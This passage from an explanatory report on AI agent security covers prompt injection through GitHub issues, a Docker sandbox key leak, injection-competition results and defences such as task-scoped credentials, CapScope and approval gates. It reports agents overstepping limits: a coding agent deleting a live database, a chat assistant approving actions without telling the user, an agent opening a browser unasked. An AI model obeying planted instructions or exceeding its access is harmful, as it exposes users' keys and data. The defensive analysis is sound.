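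In August 2026, Novee Security reported that it had attacked agents from three makers in this way. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* summarises the results:

- With Anthropic's Claude Code, hidden instructions in a GitHub issue could run code on the build server, which could expose tokens and let the attacker change the repository. A later flaw let data leave through requests to Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.
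- With Google's Gemini CLI, an attacker could reach credentials held by another program on the server. This flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.
- With OpenAI's Codex, an attacker could leave a file behind in one agent's run that then influenced a second agent.

These were demonstrations, and the makers have issued fixes. But Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories.

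The agent's access token is often more useful to a thief than the files on the build server. The server usually works on a copy of one project, which anyone can download if the project is public, but the token may let its holder change the project itself. Suppose 20,000 companies automatically install each new version of a free program. An attacker who steals a token that can publish new versions could get his own code into all 20,000 companies. If the agent only sorts bug reports, its token needs only permission to label them, and an attacker who stole it could do little more than mislabel some.

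Novee therefore advises companies to limit what these tokens can do. Hiding them from the agent is difficult. Microsoft (2026) found in June that Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs the agent on GitHub's build servers, could expose credentials when it processed untrusted issues or comments. The software could remove credentials from the environment of shell commands, but the agent's file-reading tool didn't have the same protection and could still read a key. Anthropic blocked this route in version 2.1.128.

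### What does a sandbox stop?

A sandbox's limits apply whatever command started a program, so they don't depend on predicting what the program will do, as command rules do. The table lists the main kinds of limit separately because not every product includes all of them.

| Limit | What it stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Writing files** | Deleting personal files or changing the shell's settings | The agent deletes the project itself |
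| **Reading files** | Opening stored keys and private documents | The agent reads a key kept inside the project |
| **Processes** | Reading another program's credentials or shutting it down | A program inside the sandbox misuses what the sandbox permits |
| **Network** | Sending data to unknown servers or downloading from them | Data leaves through an approved service |

In the malicious package example, a limit on reading would protect the SSH key, and a limit on writing would protect the shell's settings. Neither would undo damage to the project. In the PocketOS case, a limit on writing local files would not have helped, because the database was on Railway's servers. The sandbox would have had to hide the file with the token or block the connection to Railway.

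GitLab offers a fairly typical sandbox for agents on its build servers. A job can write only to its working directory and a temporary folder, can't read the folder where SSH keys are normally stored, and can connect only to approved domains. GitLab warns that each approved service widens the agent's access, because an agent that takes over a service can use that service's connections. Data left Copilot through Bing for much the same reason.

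If GitLab's sandbox can't start, the job runs without it by default, and the only sign is a warning in the log. Since version 19.6, an administrator can make such jobs fail instead. GitLab says even this setting can't guarantee isolation when a project supplies its own software image, because the check only confirms that the sandbox program is present, and the project chooses that program.

Developers may switch a sandbox off because it gets in the way of their work. Zhong and colleagues linked 41 of their reports to sandboxes that suited the work badly, for example by blocking tests or builds. When a command fails this way, Codex and Cursor offer to run it again without protection. A developer who sees this prompt often enough is likely to start saying yes, which is known as approval fatigue.

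### Can a developer undo what an agent has done?

Programmers use Git to recover earlier versions of their work, but it only partly protects them from an agent. Git doesn't track files outside the project or those the developer has set it to ignore, and the agent can delete the folder where Git stores its history.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that sits beneath all the programs an agent runs and records the changes they make. When a command alters a file, YoloFS saves the new version separately and leaves the original untouched. The agent continues working with the new version. At the end, the developer reviews the changes and decides whether to apply them to her real files, a step the agent can't take for her.

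YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed. If a routine check deleted source code, the agent can return to the previous snapshot and try something else. A snapshot can't undo reading a secret, so YoloFS can pause the command and ask the developer first. The question names the file, which is easier to judge than a long command. If the developer doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies access to the file.

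In a test of 11 ordinary-looking tasks, such as tidying code or installing software, the command also did hidden damage. Claude Code with YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in 8 tasks. In the other 3, it accepted the changes as normal, but they still needed the developer's approval. In one of these 3, a script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took for a normal part of the process.

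The researchers also ran 112 routine tasks, each a single file operation, to find out whether the extra protection got in the way. They counted each time a user had to respond.

| Agent | 11 tasks with hidden damage | Success on 112 routine tasks | User responses per routine task |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Code with YoloFS** | Reversed 8; held 3 for review | 99% | 0.4 |
| **Claude Code** | Failed 10; asked the user in 1 | 98% | 0.9 |
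| **Codex** | Asked to run the commands outside its sandbox | 100% | 0.4 |
| **Copilot** | Failed 10; asked the user in 1 | 96% | 1.3 |
| **Gemini** | Failed 9; could not run the command in 2 | 75% | 2.2 |

Codex did as well as YoloFS on the routine tasks, so the two differ mainly in the first column. When Codex asked the developer for approval, it showed her the command but not the hidden damage, so she could easily have approved it.

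The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to notice. In a build that changes thousands of files, both the agent and the developer might overlook one. The tests also used Claude Code on Sonnet 4.6, and newer models may catch more of the damage with or without YoloFS. The slowdown from YoloFS seems small, since reading and writing a large file stayed within about 2% of normal speed.

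YoloFS can hold back only changes to files. It can't undo a sent email, a published package or a request to delete a database at Railway. It might still have helped PocketOS by requiring Crane's permission before the agent opened the file with the token. But by default it requires permission for files in the home directory and lets the agent work freely inside the project, so this protection would have depended on where he kept the file.

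### How did Docker's sandbox expose keys that were never inside it?

Docker Sandboxes runs each coding agent in a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel and network. The agent can access only the project folder on the developer's computer. According to PCQuest, a proxy outside the virtual machine logs in to services such as Anthropic or GitHub. The agent can therefore use the developer's API keys without receiving them, so it can't leak them if it is hijacked.

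On 30 November 2026, Peyton Kennedy of Endor Labs, a software security company, published a way to steal the keys anyway. *CVE-2026-136998* describes an attack through a third-party agent kit, a packaged configuration for an agent. The developer approves the kit once, when it is harmless, and a later update makes Docker send her real key to the attacker.

According to SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026), the fault was that Docker recorded which domains the developer had authorised but didn't check the destination again on later runs. An updated kit could redirect requests to the attacker's server without breaking out of the virtual machine, and Docker would attach the key with no new prompt.

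This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy, because the proxy had the developer's authority to use the key, but the kit determined where the request went. This kind of proxy, which Anthropic's cloud sessions also use, keeps the credential safe only if it checks every request's destination.

Testing only the sandbox's isolation would not have revealed the flaw. A writer for DZone spent two weeks probing Docker's sandbox and confirmed that it held no API keys, even though the agent could make authenticated calls. He tested version 0.31.1, and Docker introduced the flaw in 0.43.0, but the flawed version would have passed the same check because it also kept the keys outside the sandbox.

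The flaw affected connections to 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. Kennedy demonstrated it with a test key for Anthropic, and PCQuest reports no confirmed widespread exploitation. A thief could use a model provider's key to run up charges, or a GitHub token to read private code if the token's permissions allowed it.

Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0, which makes the proxy enforce the approved destinations. Upgrading doesn't cancel a key that has already leaked, and Docker's logs didn't show when it added a key to a request. A developer who used third-party kits with an affected version would have to check her accounts with the services for unexpected activity, or replace the keys.

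## Which type carries the most risk?

Individual incidents can't show which type carries the most risk, because researchers choose which products to attack and reporters choose which losses to cover. *36% of Successful AI Coding Agent Attacks End in Remote Code Execution* (2026), a July press release from Straiker, compares the types more directly. It reports that Straiker's researchers ran thousands of attack scenarios against agents in commercial use, and that more than 1,700 attacks succeeded. In 36% of the successful attacks on coding agents, the attacker's code ran on the developer's machine. In 91% of the successful attacks on productivity agents, the agent silently sent data out. Straiker gives no percentage for custom-built agents but claims they have the widest blast radius.

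Each type is therefore the worst in some respect. Straiker's *The Enterprise's Highest-Risk Deployment* calls coding agents "the highest-risk AI you run", and the trade publication SecurityInfoWatch repeated this as a finding. But in an FAQ, Straiker writes that no single type is the most dangerous, because the risk depends on the blast radius. The figures better support the FAQ. Straiker sells testing and protection for all three types, so it has a reason to make each look alarming but little reason to single one out.

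### What do the 36% and the 91% measure?

Both figures are shares of successful attacks, so they don't show how often attacks succeed. Suppose researchers attack a coding agent 10,000 times and succeed 100 times, and their code runs on the developer's machine in 36 of those cases. The reported figure would be 36%, but their code ran in only 0.36% of all the attacks. If they attack a mail assistant 200 times and also succeed 100 times, with 91 thefts, the reported figure would be 91%, and 45.5% of all the attacks ended in theft. If the two attack totals were swapped, the coding agent would be the easier target, but both reported figures would stay the same.

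Straiker's account of its methods doesn't give the number of attempts for any type. The overall success rate is also unknown, because "thousands" of scenarios could mean 2,000, for a rate of about 85%, or 9,000, for a rate of about 19%.

The shares also depend on which attacks Straiker's researchers chose to try. Straiker says they prioritize finding new patterns across many agents over studying one agent in depth. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but real attackers may prefer an old trick that works. It is also unclear what counts as one exploit. One version of Straiker's methods page calls the 1,700 exploits "distinct", while another calls them "successful". A trick that works against five products might count as one distinct exploit but five successful ones.

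The percentages are more useful for showing what form the damage takes. Coding agents had the highest rate of code execution of any type, which Straiker stresses, but this is hardly surprising because running commands is their main job and many productivity agents have no shell. The higher rate is weak evidence that their average loss is larger.

### How many attacks are behind the percentages?

Straiker also reports which connectors were involved in its successful attacks on productivity agents, and how its attacks on browser agents ended. It doesn't give the number of cases, but the percentages set a minimum. A share of 1.85%, for example, can't come from 20 cases, because one case would be 5%. Reproducing all six connector shares takes at least 64 cases, and reproducing all five browser shares takes at least 54.

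| | Published share | Cases that would produce it | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Connector: email** | 68.8% | 44 of 64 | 68.75% |
| **Connector: shared drive** | 56.2% | 36 of 64 | 56.25% |
| **Connector: documents and spreadsheets** | 14.1% | 9 of 64 | 14.06% |
| **Connector: GitHub** | 7.8% | 5 of 64 | 7.81% |
| **Connector: calendar** | 4.7% | 3 of 64 | 4.69% |
| **Connector: team chat** | 3.1% | 2 of 64 | 3.13% |
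| **Browser: data theft** | 39% | 21 of 54 | 38.89% |
| **Browser: wipes, transactions and deletions** | 37% | 20 of 54 | 37.04% |
| **Browser: harvesting of user data** | 14.81% | 8 of 54 | 14.81% |
| **Browser: misuse of credentials and sessions** | 7.41% | 4 of 54 | 7.41% |
| **Browser: code execution** | 1.85% | 1 of 54 | 1.85% |

The connector cases add up to 99 because one attack can use several connectors, while the browser cases add up to exactly 54. The 56.2% fits only if the software rounded 56.25% to the nearest even digit, as some programs do. All of this is inferred from the published shares, and multiples such as 128 and 108 would fit equally well.

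If the smaller numbers are right, these two sets contain 118 cases, about 7% of the 1,700 exploits, and one case changes a share by nearly two percentage points. The 91% could then be 58 of 64 cases.

The browser results are also hard to reconcile with the 91%. Straiker counts browser agents such as Perplexity's Comet and Claude for Chrome as productivity agents, but at most 33 of the 54 browser cases, or 61%, ended in the theft of data or credentials. Even if all 64 connector cases had ended in theft, the combined share would be 97 of 118, or 82%. So the 91% probably either excludes browser agents or includes many more cases of other kinds. A company that uses browser agents should expect more destructive actions than the 91% implies.

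### Do custom-built agents have the largest blast radius?

The claim about custom-built agents has the least evidence. Straiker's *The Internal Blast Radius* presents it in a diagram of rings that are "illustrative, not to scale" and gives no percentage to support it. The five product forms in Straiker's methods don't include custom-built agents.

In the one test that Straiker describes, the agent's defences held. Emergent, whose product builds apps with AI, asked for an attack on its personal agent, Wingman, before launch. The testers tried exploits across more than 18 connected services, including attempts to move from one service to another and to leave scheduled tasks behind. Emergent treats the model's output as a proposal that a separate control layer has to approve. Wingman is an odd example of a custom-built agent, though, because a personal agent with connectors has much the same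 access as a productivity agent.

The claim is still plausible for some agents. The default AgentCore roles, for example, gave one agent access to the memories of all the others in the account. But Straiker is wrong to add that the other two types "never touch" the internal systems and data that custom-built agents reach. A coding agent deleted PocketOS's live customer database, and more than a fifth of the local agents that Token Security found in its customers' systems had direct access to databases or similar sources.

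### What would a ranking need?

To rank the types by the harm attackers do, a company would need to know how many times a year attackers try each type, what share of attempts succeed and how much a success costs on average. Multiplying the three gives the expected yearly loss. The invented company in the example below has 50 coding agents, 400 productivity agents and one custom-built agent.

| Invented company | Coding agents | Productivity agents | Custom-built agent |
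|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks per year** | 200 | 2,000 | 10 |
| **Attacks that succeed** | 1% | 0.5% | 2% |
| **Average loss per success** | €50,000 | €8,000 | €300,000 |
| **Expected yearly loss** | €100,000 | €80,000 | €60,000 |
| **Expected yearly loss per agent** | €2,000 | €200 | €60,000 |
| **Yearly loss if a better model halves the success rate against coding agents** | €50,000 | €80,000 | €60,000 |
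| **Yearly loss if the custom-built agent opens to the public and attracts 50 attacks** | €100,000 | €80,000 | €300,000 |

Coding agents cost this company the most at first, but halving one success rate makes them the least expensive of the three types. If the company opens its custom-built agent to the public, that agent becomes the most expensive by far, even with the same credentials and model.

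The ranking also depends on whether the company measures loss per type or per agent. Productivity agents cause a larger total loss than the custom-built agent, but only because there are 400 of them. A security team deciding which agent to examine first should start with the custom-built one, while a team choosing a setting for all 400 mail assistants should use the total loss.

Average losses also don't show how often losses occur or how large each one is. The company loses about €8,000 ten times a year through the productivity agents, which it can budget for. The custom-built agent has only about an 18% chance of being successfully attacked in a year, but one successful attack costs €300,000. A small company might reasonably worry more about that agent even though its expected loss is the lowest.

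Straiker's 36% and 91% could help only with the average-loss row, by showing what kind of damage to expect. Attack frequency is probably the hardest number to find, and vendors don't even agree on which type is most exposed. Token Security says production agents, which are mostly custom-built, are the most exposed to prompt injection because they act on customers' messages and other outside input. Straiker emphasizes productivity agents more, for much the same reason.

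Accident risk needs a separate calculation from attack risk. Most reported cases of coding agents destroying files involved no attacker, so a company that counted only attacks would underestimate the losses from coding agents.

### Do independent tests agree on an order?

No independent study from 2026 seems to compare the three types directly. The closest is *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a public competition run by Gray Swan. The study isn't fully independent, because Gray Swan sells AI security testing, and AI companies helped sponsor the competition and design the scenarios. But NIST, the US standards agency, says its AI centre and the UK AI Security Institute helped analyse the data.

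The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. To succeed, an attempt generally had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the final answer. The success rate was 4.82% against agents using tools such as shop or calendar functions, 3.13% against agents controlling a screen and 2.51% against coding agents.

These settings don't match the three types. A tool-using agent that handles orders could be custom-built, while one that sorts mail would be a productivity agent. Dziemian and colleagues also describe the rates as upper bounds, because participants saw the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. The rates aren't fully comparable across settings either, because three of the models couldn't process screenshots and were left out of the screen-control tests.

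The rates don't measure losses. A scenario in which the agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read counts as one success, and so does a scenario in which a coding agent adds a backdoor to a program.

The choice of model mattered more than the setting. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 17-fold difference, while rates in the highest and lowest settings differed by less than a factor of two. Most models were weakest when using tools, but Opus 4.5 was weakest when controlling a screen.

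Later tests produced different rankings. The table adds results for Claude Fable 5.1 from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) and for the older Claude Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat. All the Claude tests ran without the extra safeguards against prompt injection. The rows measure success differently, so the useful comparison is within each row.

| Test | Using tools | Coding | Controlling a screen |
|---|---|---|---|
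| **Public competition, 13 models: share of attempts** | 4.82% | 2.51% | 3.13% |
| **Fixed set of attacks on Fable 5.1: success within 15 attempts** | 0.0% | 0.3% | 4.1% |
| **Trained attacker against Fable 5.1: share of attempts** | No result | 9.26% | 0.07% |
| **Attacks on Opus 4.6: success within 200 attempts** | No result | 0% | 78.6% |

Each setting has the worst result in at least one row. Even for the same model, Fable 5.1, the ranking of the settings depends on the attacker. The trained attacker is an earlier version of the Gray Swan tool that succeeded in 56.87% of attempts.

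The 9.26% for coding also depends on which model answered the requests. According to Anthropic, the filter for hacking-related requests sent 95% of the coding requests in this test to the older Claude Opus 4.8. No attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A change to the filter could therefore reverse the order again.

### What happens when one agent combines several types?

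A ranking by type also assumes that each agent belongs to one type. Token Security reports that local agents are changing from developer tools into general assistants for all employees. Among its customers, 9.8% of local agents use three or more identities, and 15.9% use four or more MCP servers.

Desktop agents can combine a mail assistant's connectors with a coding agent's access to the computer. Straiker expects them to be the next generation after coding agents and gives OpenClaw as an example. An office worker might connect one to her mailbox and let it open the files on her laptop. A stranger could then email an instruction that gets the agent to read a password from a settings file and send it out through the mail connector. A mail assistant on a provider's server couldn't open the settings file, and a coding agent without a mail connector wouldn't have received the email.

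Browser agents can use sessions in which the user is already logged in. After a login, a website usually stores a cookie that the browser sends with each request, so the user doesn't have to log in again. If the agent uses the same browser, the site treats its clicks as hers. OAuth scopes don't apply to those clicks. For example, a user might give her mail assistant only the gmail.readonly scope, but then let a browser agent open Gmail in her logged-in browser, where the agent can also send and delete messages. Some sites require the password again before a payment or another sensitive action, but many actions don't require it.

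The same browser also exposes the agent to a lot of text from strangers. Anthropic points out that every web page, embedded document and advertisement an agent meets could carry an instruction. In Anthropic's own tests of browser use, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2.64% of attempts without safeguards and in none with auto mode on. Anthropic wrote those attacks against an older model, so new attacks might succeed more often.

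A coding agent that connects to company systems through MCP can have more access than the developer using it. Suppose a developer connects her agent to the company's ticketing system and customer database so that it can investigate faults. If the database's MCP server uses a service account, the agent may be able to read records that her login can't open. Instructions in a customer's ticket could then lead the agent to query those records and send them out through the shell. A sandbox around the shell might stop the agent from sending the records, but it wouldn't limit the query, which runs on the company's server.

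### Why can the combined reach exceed the sum of the parts?

Attackers can steal data through an agent only if it meets all three of Willison's conditions: it reads untrusted text, it has access to private data, and it can send data out. If a company merges two agents that each lack one of these, the merged agent can meet all three.

The number of possible routes for stealing data through an agent is the number of untrusted sources it reads, times the number of private data stores it can access, times the number of ways it can send data out. Suppose a mail assistant reads three untrusted sources and can access two private stores, but can't send anything out. It has 3 × 2 × 0 = 0 routes. A coding agent that works only on trusted in-house code and can access three other private stores and two outside services has 0 × 3 × 2 = 0 routes. An agent with the access of both has 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 routes,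 though some of them may not work in practice.

An agent can also use its access to gain more. If it can both read a user's mailbox and operate a browser, it could request a password reset, open the emailed link and log in to an account that nobody connected to it. A hijacked agent might do this on an attacker's instructions, and one that hasn't been hijacked might do it to get past a login page blocking its task. Two-factor authentication would often stop it, unless the code also arrives by email.

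Straiker similarly points out that attackers can combine several of a custom-built agent's low-privilege tools to do what no single tool allows. A reviewer who approves each tool separately could miss this risk.

### Is the product label a safe guide?

Willison describes a coding agent that did more than edit code. He asked Claude Code to find out why a horizontal scrollbar appeared in his software, then left the computer. When he returned, his machine was opening a window in his regular Firefox browser and going to the relevant page. He had not told Claude Code to use browser automation. Nothing bad happened, but a company that had assessed this agent only as a code-editing tool would have left the browser out of its assessment.

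Agents with the same label can also have very different access. Token Security found that 41% of the agentic chatbots with outside tools could both read and write data. Other agentic chatbots can only search documents. Token Security's local agent category ranges from a sandboxed code editor to an assistant that acts alone across many systems.

Token Security therefore rates an agent by multiplying its access by its autonomy, meaning how much it can do without human approval. The company sells a product that maps agents' access, so the method suits its business. Neither access nor autonomy has a unit, so multiplying them doesn't produce a measurement. The method also doesn't separately consider where an agent can send data, which OpenAI's definition of reach includes. But it is safer than relying on the agent's type because it starts from the permissions and credentials the agent actually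 has.

For a combined agent, the assessment has to cover everything the agent can use in one session, including browser logins, stored keys and the service accounts behind its MCP servers. The assessment also goes out of date. Token Security observes that low-risk agents gradually gain access as users add connections and relax approvals. A mail assistant that a company approved as read-only in January might be able to send email and use a shared drive and a browser by June, all under the same product label.

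## How far can each agent's access be narrowed?

Companies usually fix an agent's access at setup, so they tend to grant whatever any task might need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that connects to GitHub with an older type of access token. The token lets the agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository the developer can open. To summarise one repository's open issues, the agent needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository.

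GitHub also offers tokens that give read-only access to a single repository. But the developer's next request may require writing code to fix a failing build, and the one after that may involve another repository. Most people will presumably grant broad access once rather than replace the token for every job. Agents don't make up for this broad access by choosing more limited tools. In a study that Parkinson and colleagues cite, 6 of 11 agents picked a more powerful tool than the job needed in over 30% of cases.

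A company can grant access separately for each task, split a job among agents with different permissions, or require a person to approve the riskiest steps. These options are better than giving one agent a fixed set of permissions.

### How do task-scoped credentials work?

A task-scoped credential gives an agent access for one job and then expires. OpenAI describes most of the process, and Noyan's proposed system adds a first step that works out what the job needs. Suppose an account manager asks an agent to email a customer, Brandt, a list of its open support tickets:

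1. A program outside the agent reads the request and works out what it requires, which is reading Brandt's tickets and sending Brandt an email.
2. A trusted service issues a task token, which records who asked, which agent is doing the work and what the task permits.
3. When the agent needs the tickets, the harness exchanges the task token for a credential that can only read Brandt's tickets and lasts ten minutes. It makes a second exchange for the email.
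4. The ticket system checks the credential at every request. If a planted instruction makes the agent ask for another customer's tickets, the system refuses.
5. The credentials expire, and the next task starts without them.

The first step has to happen outside the agent, because a hijacked agent would ask for everything, and before the agent reads anything a stranger could have written. The check in the fourth step should happen in the system that holds the data or moves the money, as it should when a company passes on the user's identity.

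Limiting what a credential can access usually helps more than shortening how long it lasts. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds, so a token for the whole Railway account would not have helped even if it expired after ten minutes. A token limited to the staging project would have helped even if it never expired. A short lifetime mainly helps when a credential leaks into a log or settings file and someone finds it later.

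Some credentials can be narrower still. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), recommends transaction tokens for requests that pass between a service's internal components. Each token covers one transaction with fixed details, so a thief could not use a token for a €7,500 payment to pay €45,000.

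### How much exposure does task scoping remove?

Noyan tested the first step, deciding what a task needs, in two papers. For the July 2026 paper, Noyan had a language model write 600 requests that employees of a fictional software company might send to an agent. In a separate pass, a model chose the permissions each request needed from a list of 15, such as reading the database or sending email outside the company. One reviewer then labelled 60 of the requests without seeing the model's choices. His labels differed from the model's on 20 of them, and on review he attributed slightly more of these differences to his own mistakes than to the model's.

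The exercise also exposed gaps in the company's rules. In 46 cases, a plausible request needed a permission that the employee's department wasn't allowed to have. For example, the rules did not cover engineers receiving email from outside. Noyan corrected the rules and regenerated the requests, which left three such cases. Real companies could probably test their rules the same way before enforcing limits.

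*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, September 2026) trained a classifier on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100. The classifier has 355 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and training took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor. Compared with an agent that always held all 15 permissions, fixed limits for each department reduced severity-weighted exposure by 27.9%. Adding the classifier raised the reduction to 84.4%.

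To calculate these figures, Noyan gave each permission a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk. Four permissions have a weight of 3, eight have 2 and three have 1, so an agent that holds them all scores 31. The share removed is the total weight of the permissions withheld, divided by 31.

The table applies the same method to an invented agent with five permissions: reading the customer database (3), sending outside email (3), making web requests (2), reading tickets (2) and reading the company wiki (1). The total is 11. The agent's task is to list this week's open tickets, so it needs only permission to read tickets.

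| Invented example | Permissions granted | Weight withheld | Exposure removed | Can the agent do the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No limits** | All five | 0 | 0% | Yes |
| **Department limit** | All except outside email | 3 | 27% | Yes |
| **Classifier grants one too many** | Tickets and wiki | 8 | 73% | Yes |
| **Classifier is exactly right** | Tickets | 9 | 82% | Yes |
| **Classifier picks the wrong one** | Wiki | 10 | 91% | No |
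| **Agent gets nothing** | None | 11 | 100% | No |

The last two rows score best because the metric counts every permission withheld, including those the task needed. The 84.4% therefore means little without the failure rate. In Noyan's test, 23% of tasks lacked at least one permission they needed.

Comparing the classifier with an agent that can access everything also overstates the improvement many companies would see, since they already set some limits by role. But even with department limits in place, the classifier removed 78.3% of the remaining exposure.

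On average, 4.85 of the 31 points remained after both limits. According to Noyan's figures, only 0.53 of those points came from permissions the task didn't require. The agent needed the rest for its work, so a better classifier could remove very little of the remaining exposure. An attacker who hijacks the agent while it is emailing Brandt can still misuse its permission to send that email.

Before the experiments, Noyan set a standard for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a permission they needed, and the share of correct grants, averaged across permissions, had to be at least 90%. None of the six settings he tried met both conditions. The strictest one got 94% of its grants right but left 27% of tasks without a permission they needed. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and fairly small commercial model, reduced that to 11% at comparable settings, but granted nearly twice as much unneeded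 access by weight.

Noyan also tested his fixed bans, such as the one on combining database access with web requests. The bans removed nothing more when applied after the classifier. With the classifier switched off, they reduced exposure in three of the six departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Almost all the blocked tasks needed only one of the two permissions, but lost it because the department's limit also included the other. Noyan suggests applying a ban only when an agent that has used one permission tries to use the second. This seems a better design, but he hasn't tested it.

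The 600 synthetic requests all describe legitimate work, so they can't show whether any of this stops attacks. An attacker could try to influence the text the classifier reads, for example through an email that an employee pastes into her request. The classifier would then grant the access the attacker asked for, up to the department's limit.

They are also a weak guide to how often real work would fail. Noyan's generator added typos and varied the tone, but a real employee might write "can you sort out the Brandt thing?" and expect the agent to know what she means. The classifier was trained and tested on the same six departments of the same company. With only 100 test requests, sampling error alone means the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 32%.

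No agent carried out the tasks. Fault investigations are again the hard case, because it may become clear that the agent also needs the source code only after it reads the ticket. A classifier that sees only the first request must either withhold that access or grant broad access in advance.

### Can splitting a job among agents protect the access it needs?

If nearly all the remaining exposure is access the task requires, the next question is which part of the system should hold that access. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, a coding harness that gives different agents different parts of a task's access.

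Before any agent reads the project, CapScope sends a model the developer's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. The model predicts which files and commands the whole job will need. The harness turns this prediction into an upper limit on access, which text in the project can't change. An orchestrator agent then hands out the work. A runner runs the tests, a patcher edits the code and a verifier reruns the tests. Each gets only part of the permitted access, and the harness checks every tool call against the permissions of the agent that made it.

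Suppose an attacker has planted a test that prints a false notice telling the agent to replace a signing key in the source code, which would let the attacker forge logins. A task-wide policy can't prevent this, because the job requires editing source code. In CapScope, the runner that reads the notice can't edit code. Code edits go through a separate patcher, which never ran the test.

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug. They planted an instruction in one of five places: the project's README, an agent instruction file, a skill file, a source comment or the test output. The instruction was to do something ordinary but unnecessary for fixing the bug, such as running one of the project's own scripts. They ran each combination three times under each of four sets of limits, for 300 runs in all. Every setup used the same four agents and the same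 model, qwen3.5-flash.

| Limits on the agents | Planted action carried out | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 47 of 75 runs (63%) | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| **One fixed list of banned actions** | 46 of 75 (61%) | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| **One policy written for the task** | 33 of 75 (44%) | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| **CapScope: separate limits for each agent** | 3 of 75 (4%) | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

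The list of banned actions had almost no effect, because it covered obvious hazards and the planted actions looked like normal work. The third row is the closest to giving a single agent a task-scoped credential. This helped, but the planted action still succeeded in 44% of runs. Most of the improvement came from dividing the same task's access among the agents.

CapScope did not make the model harder to fool. An agent still tried to carry out the planted action in 34 of the 75 runs, and the harness blocked all but three of those attempts. The three successful attacks all began with the agent instruction file, which the orchestrator normally reads. An instruction planted there can affect how the orchestrator divides the work, so a sub-agent may receive access the attacker wants it to have. The upper limit on access still applies, but it has to allow source edits.

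CapScope completed four fewer repairs than the unrestricted setup. Overly narrow predicted limits caused only two of its seven failures. In two others, the runner worked out the right fix, but it never reached the patcher. In the remaining three, the agents fixed the bug but ran out of time.

The larger drawback was that the average run took more than twice as long, partly because agents kept retrying the action the harness had blocked. Every run contained a planted instruction, so the test doesn't measure how much CapScope would slow down work on a project without one, though the delay would probably be smaller.

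CapScope still needs a sandbox. Like Claude Code's permission rules, it can't control what a permitted test script does, and some permitted search commands can read files outside the project. It was also tested on only five small repairs with one inexpensive model. That is limited evidence for large projects, where the harness would be less likely to predict the right files.

### What do today's products offer the user?

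Most people who use an agent will depend on the product's settings rather than build a classifier or a new harness. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 research proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026.

The 21 proposals are mostly designed to require little work from the user, define rules precisely, and enforce them without relying on a model's judgement. None fully achieves all three. Only six clearly let a user change or withdraw a permission later, which is surprising because an agent's access tends to grow.

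The commercial agents tended towards one of two extremes. Either they asked the user about individual actions very often, or they left the decision to a model that the user could hardly see or control:

- ChatGPT's ordinary chat asked for approval of every action that its permission settings covered, with no way to approve any in advance. In agent mode, which operates a browser on OpenAI's servers, Michael and Roesner could not set permissions at all, and ChatGPT opened Gmail freely.
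- Claude's chat offered a "Needs approval" setting, but sometimes approved actions itself without telling the user. In one case, it created an email draft this way. Short of blocking a tool, the user couldn't turn this off.
- Claude Cowork offered no way to withdraw access to a folder. New sessions started without the access, but anyone who reopened an old session got it back. The only remedies that Michael and Roesner found were operating system settings and uninstalling the app.
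- Codex had a clearly labelled automatic review, off by default, but it applied to every tool in the session or to none.

Makers change these products often, so some of these faults may no longer exist. Michael and Roesner also had only a user's view of the products, so they could not inspect how the products make decisions. But a company can repeat the most useful parts of their test in an afternoon. It can set a permission to require approval, ask the agent to do something that needs that permission, and then try to revoke it.

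### Is a person's approval worth the interruption?

An approval gate makes an action wait for a decision the agent can't make itself. It can stop an attack that uses access the task needs, which neither a classifier nor a short-lived token can do. But frequent prompts cause approval fatigue. Parkinson and colleagues cite a maker of coding agents whose users approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, but a user who expects to approve every request will probably miss the rare one that should be refused.

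An agent that asks for approval only before irreversible actions can let its user catch more harmful actions than one that asks more often. Suppose an agent asks its user to approve 60 actions a day and, out of habit, she catches only 20% of the harmful ones. If it asked about only three irreversible actions a day, she might catch 80% of the harmful ones among them. If those requests covered 70% of all harmful actions, she would catch 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% overall. With these invented figures, asking less often catches fewer harmful actions only if the requests cover less than a quarter of them.

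Choosing what a gate should cover is therefore the difficult part. Payments, contracts, published packages and permanent deletions are obvious candidates. So is anything that sends data outside the company, because disclosure can't be undone. A gate should also cover reversible changes that lead directly to irreversible ones. The invented finance agent lost €45,000 through a change of bank details, which a clerk could have reversed in a minute if she had noticed it before the payments went out.

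For other reversible actions, a delay or a backup is usually better than asking the user for approval. If a user approves deleting a volume without thinking, Railway's 48-hour delay before the deletion still leaves time to stop it.

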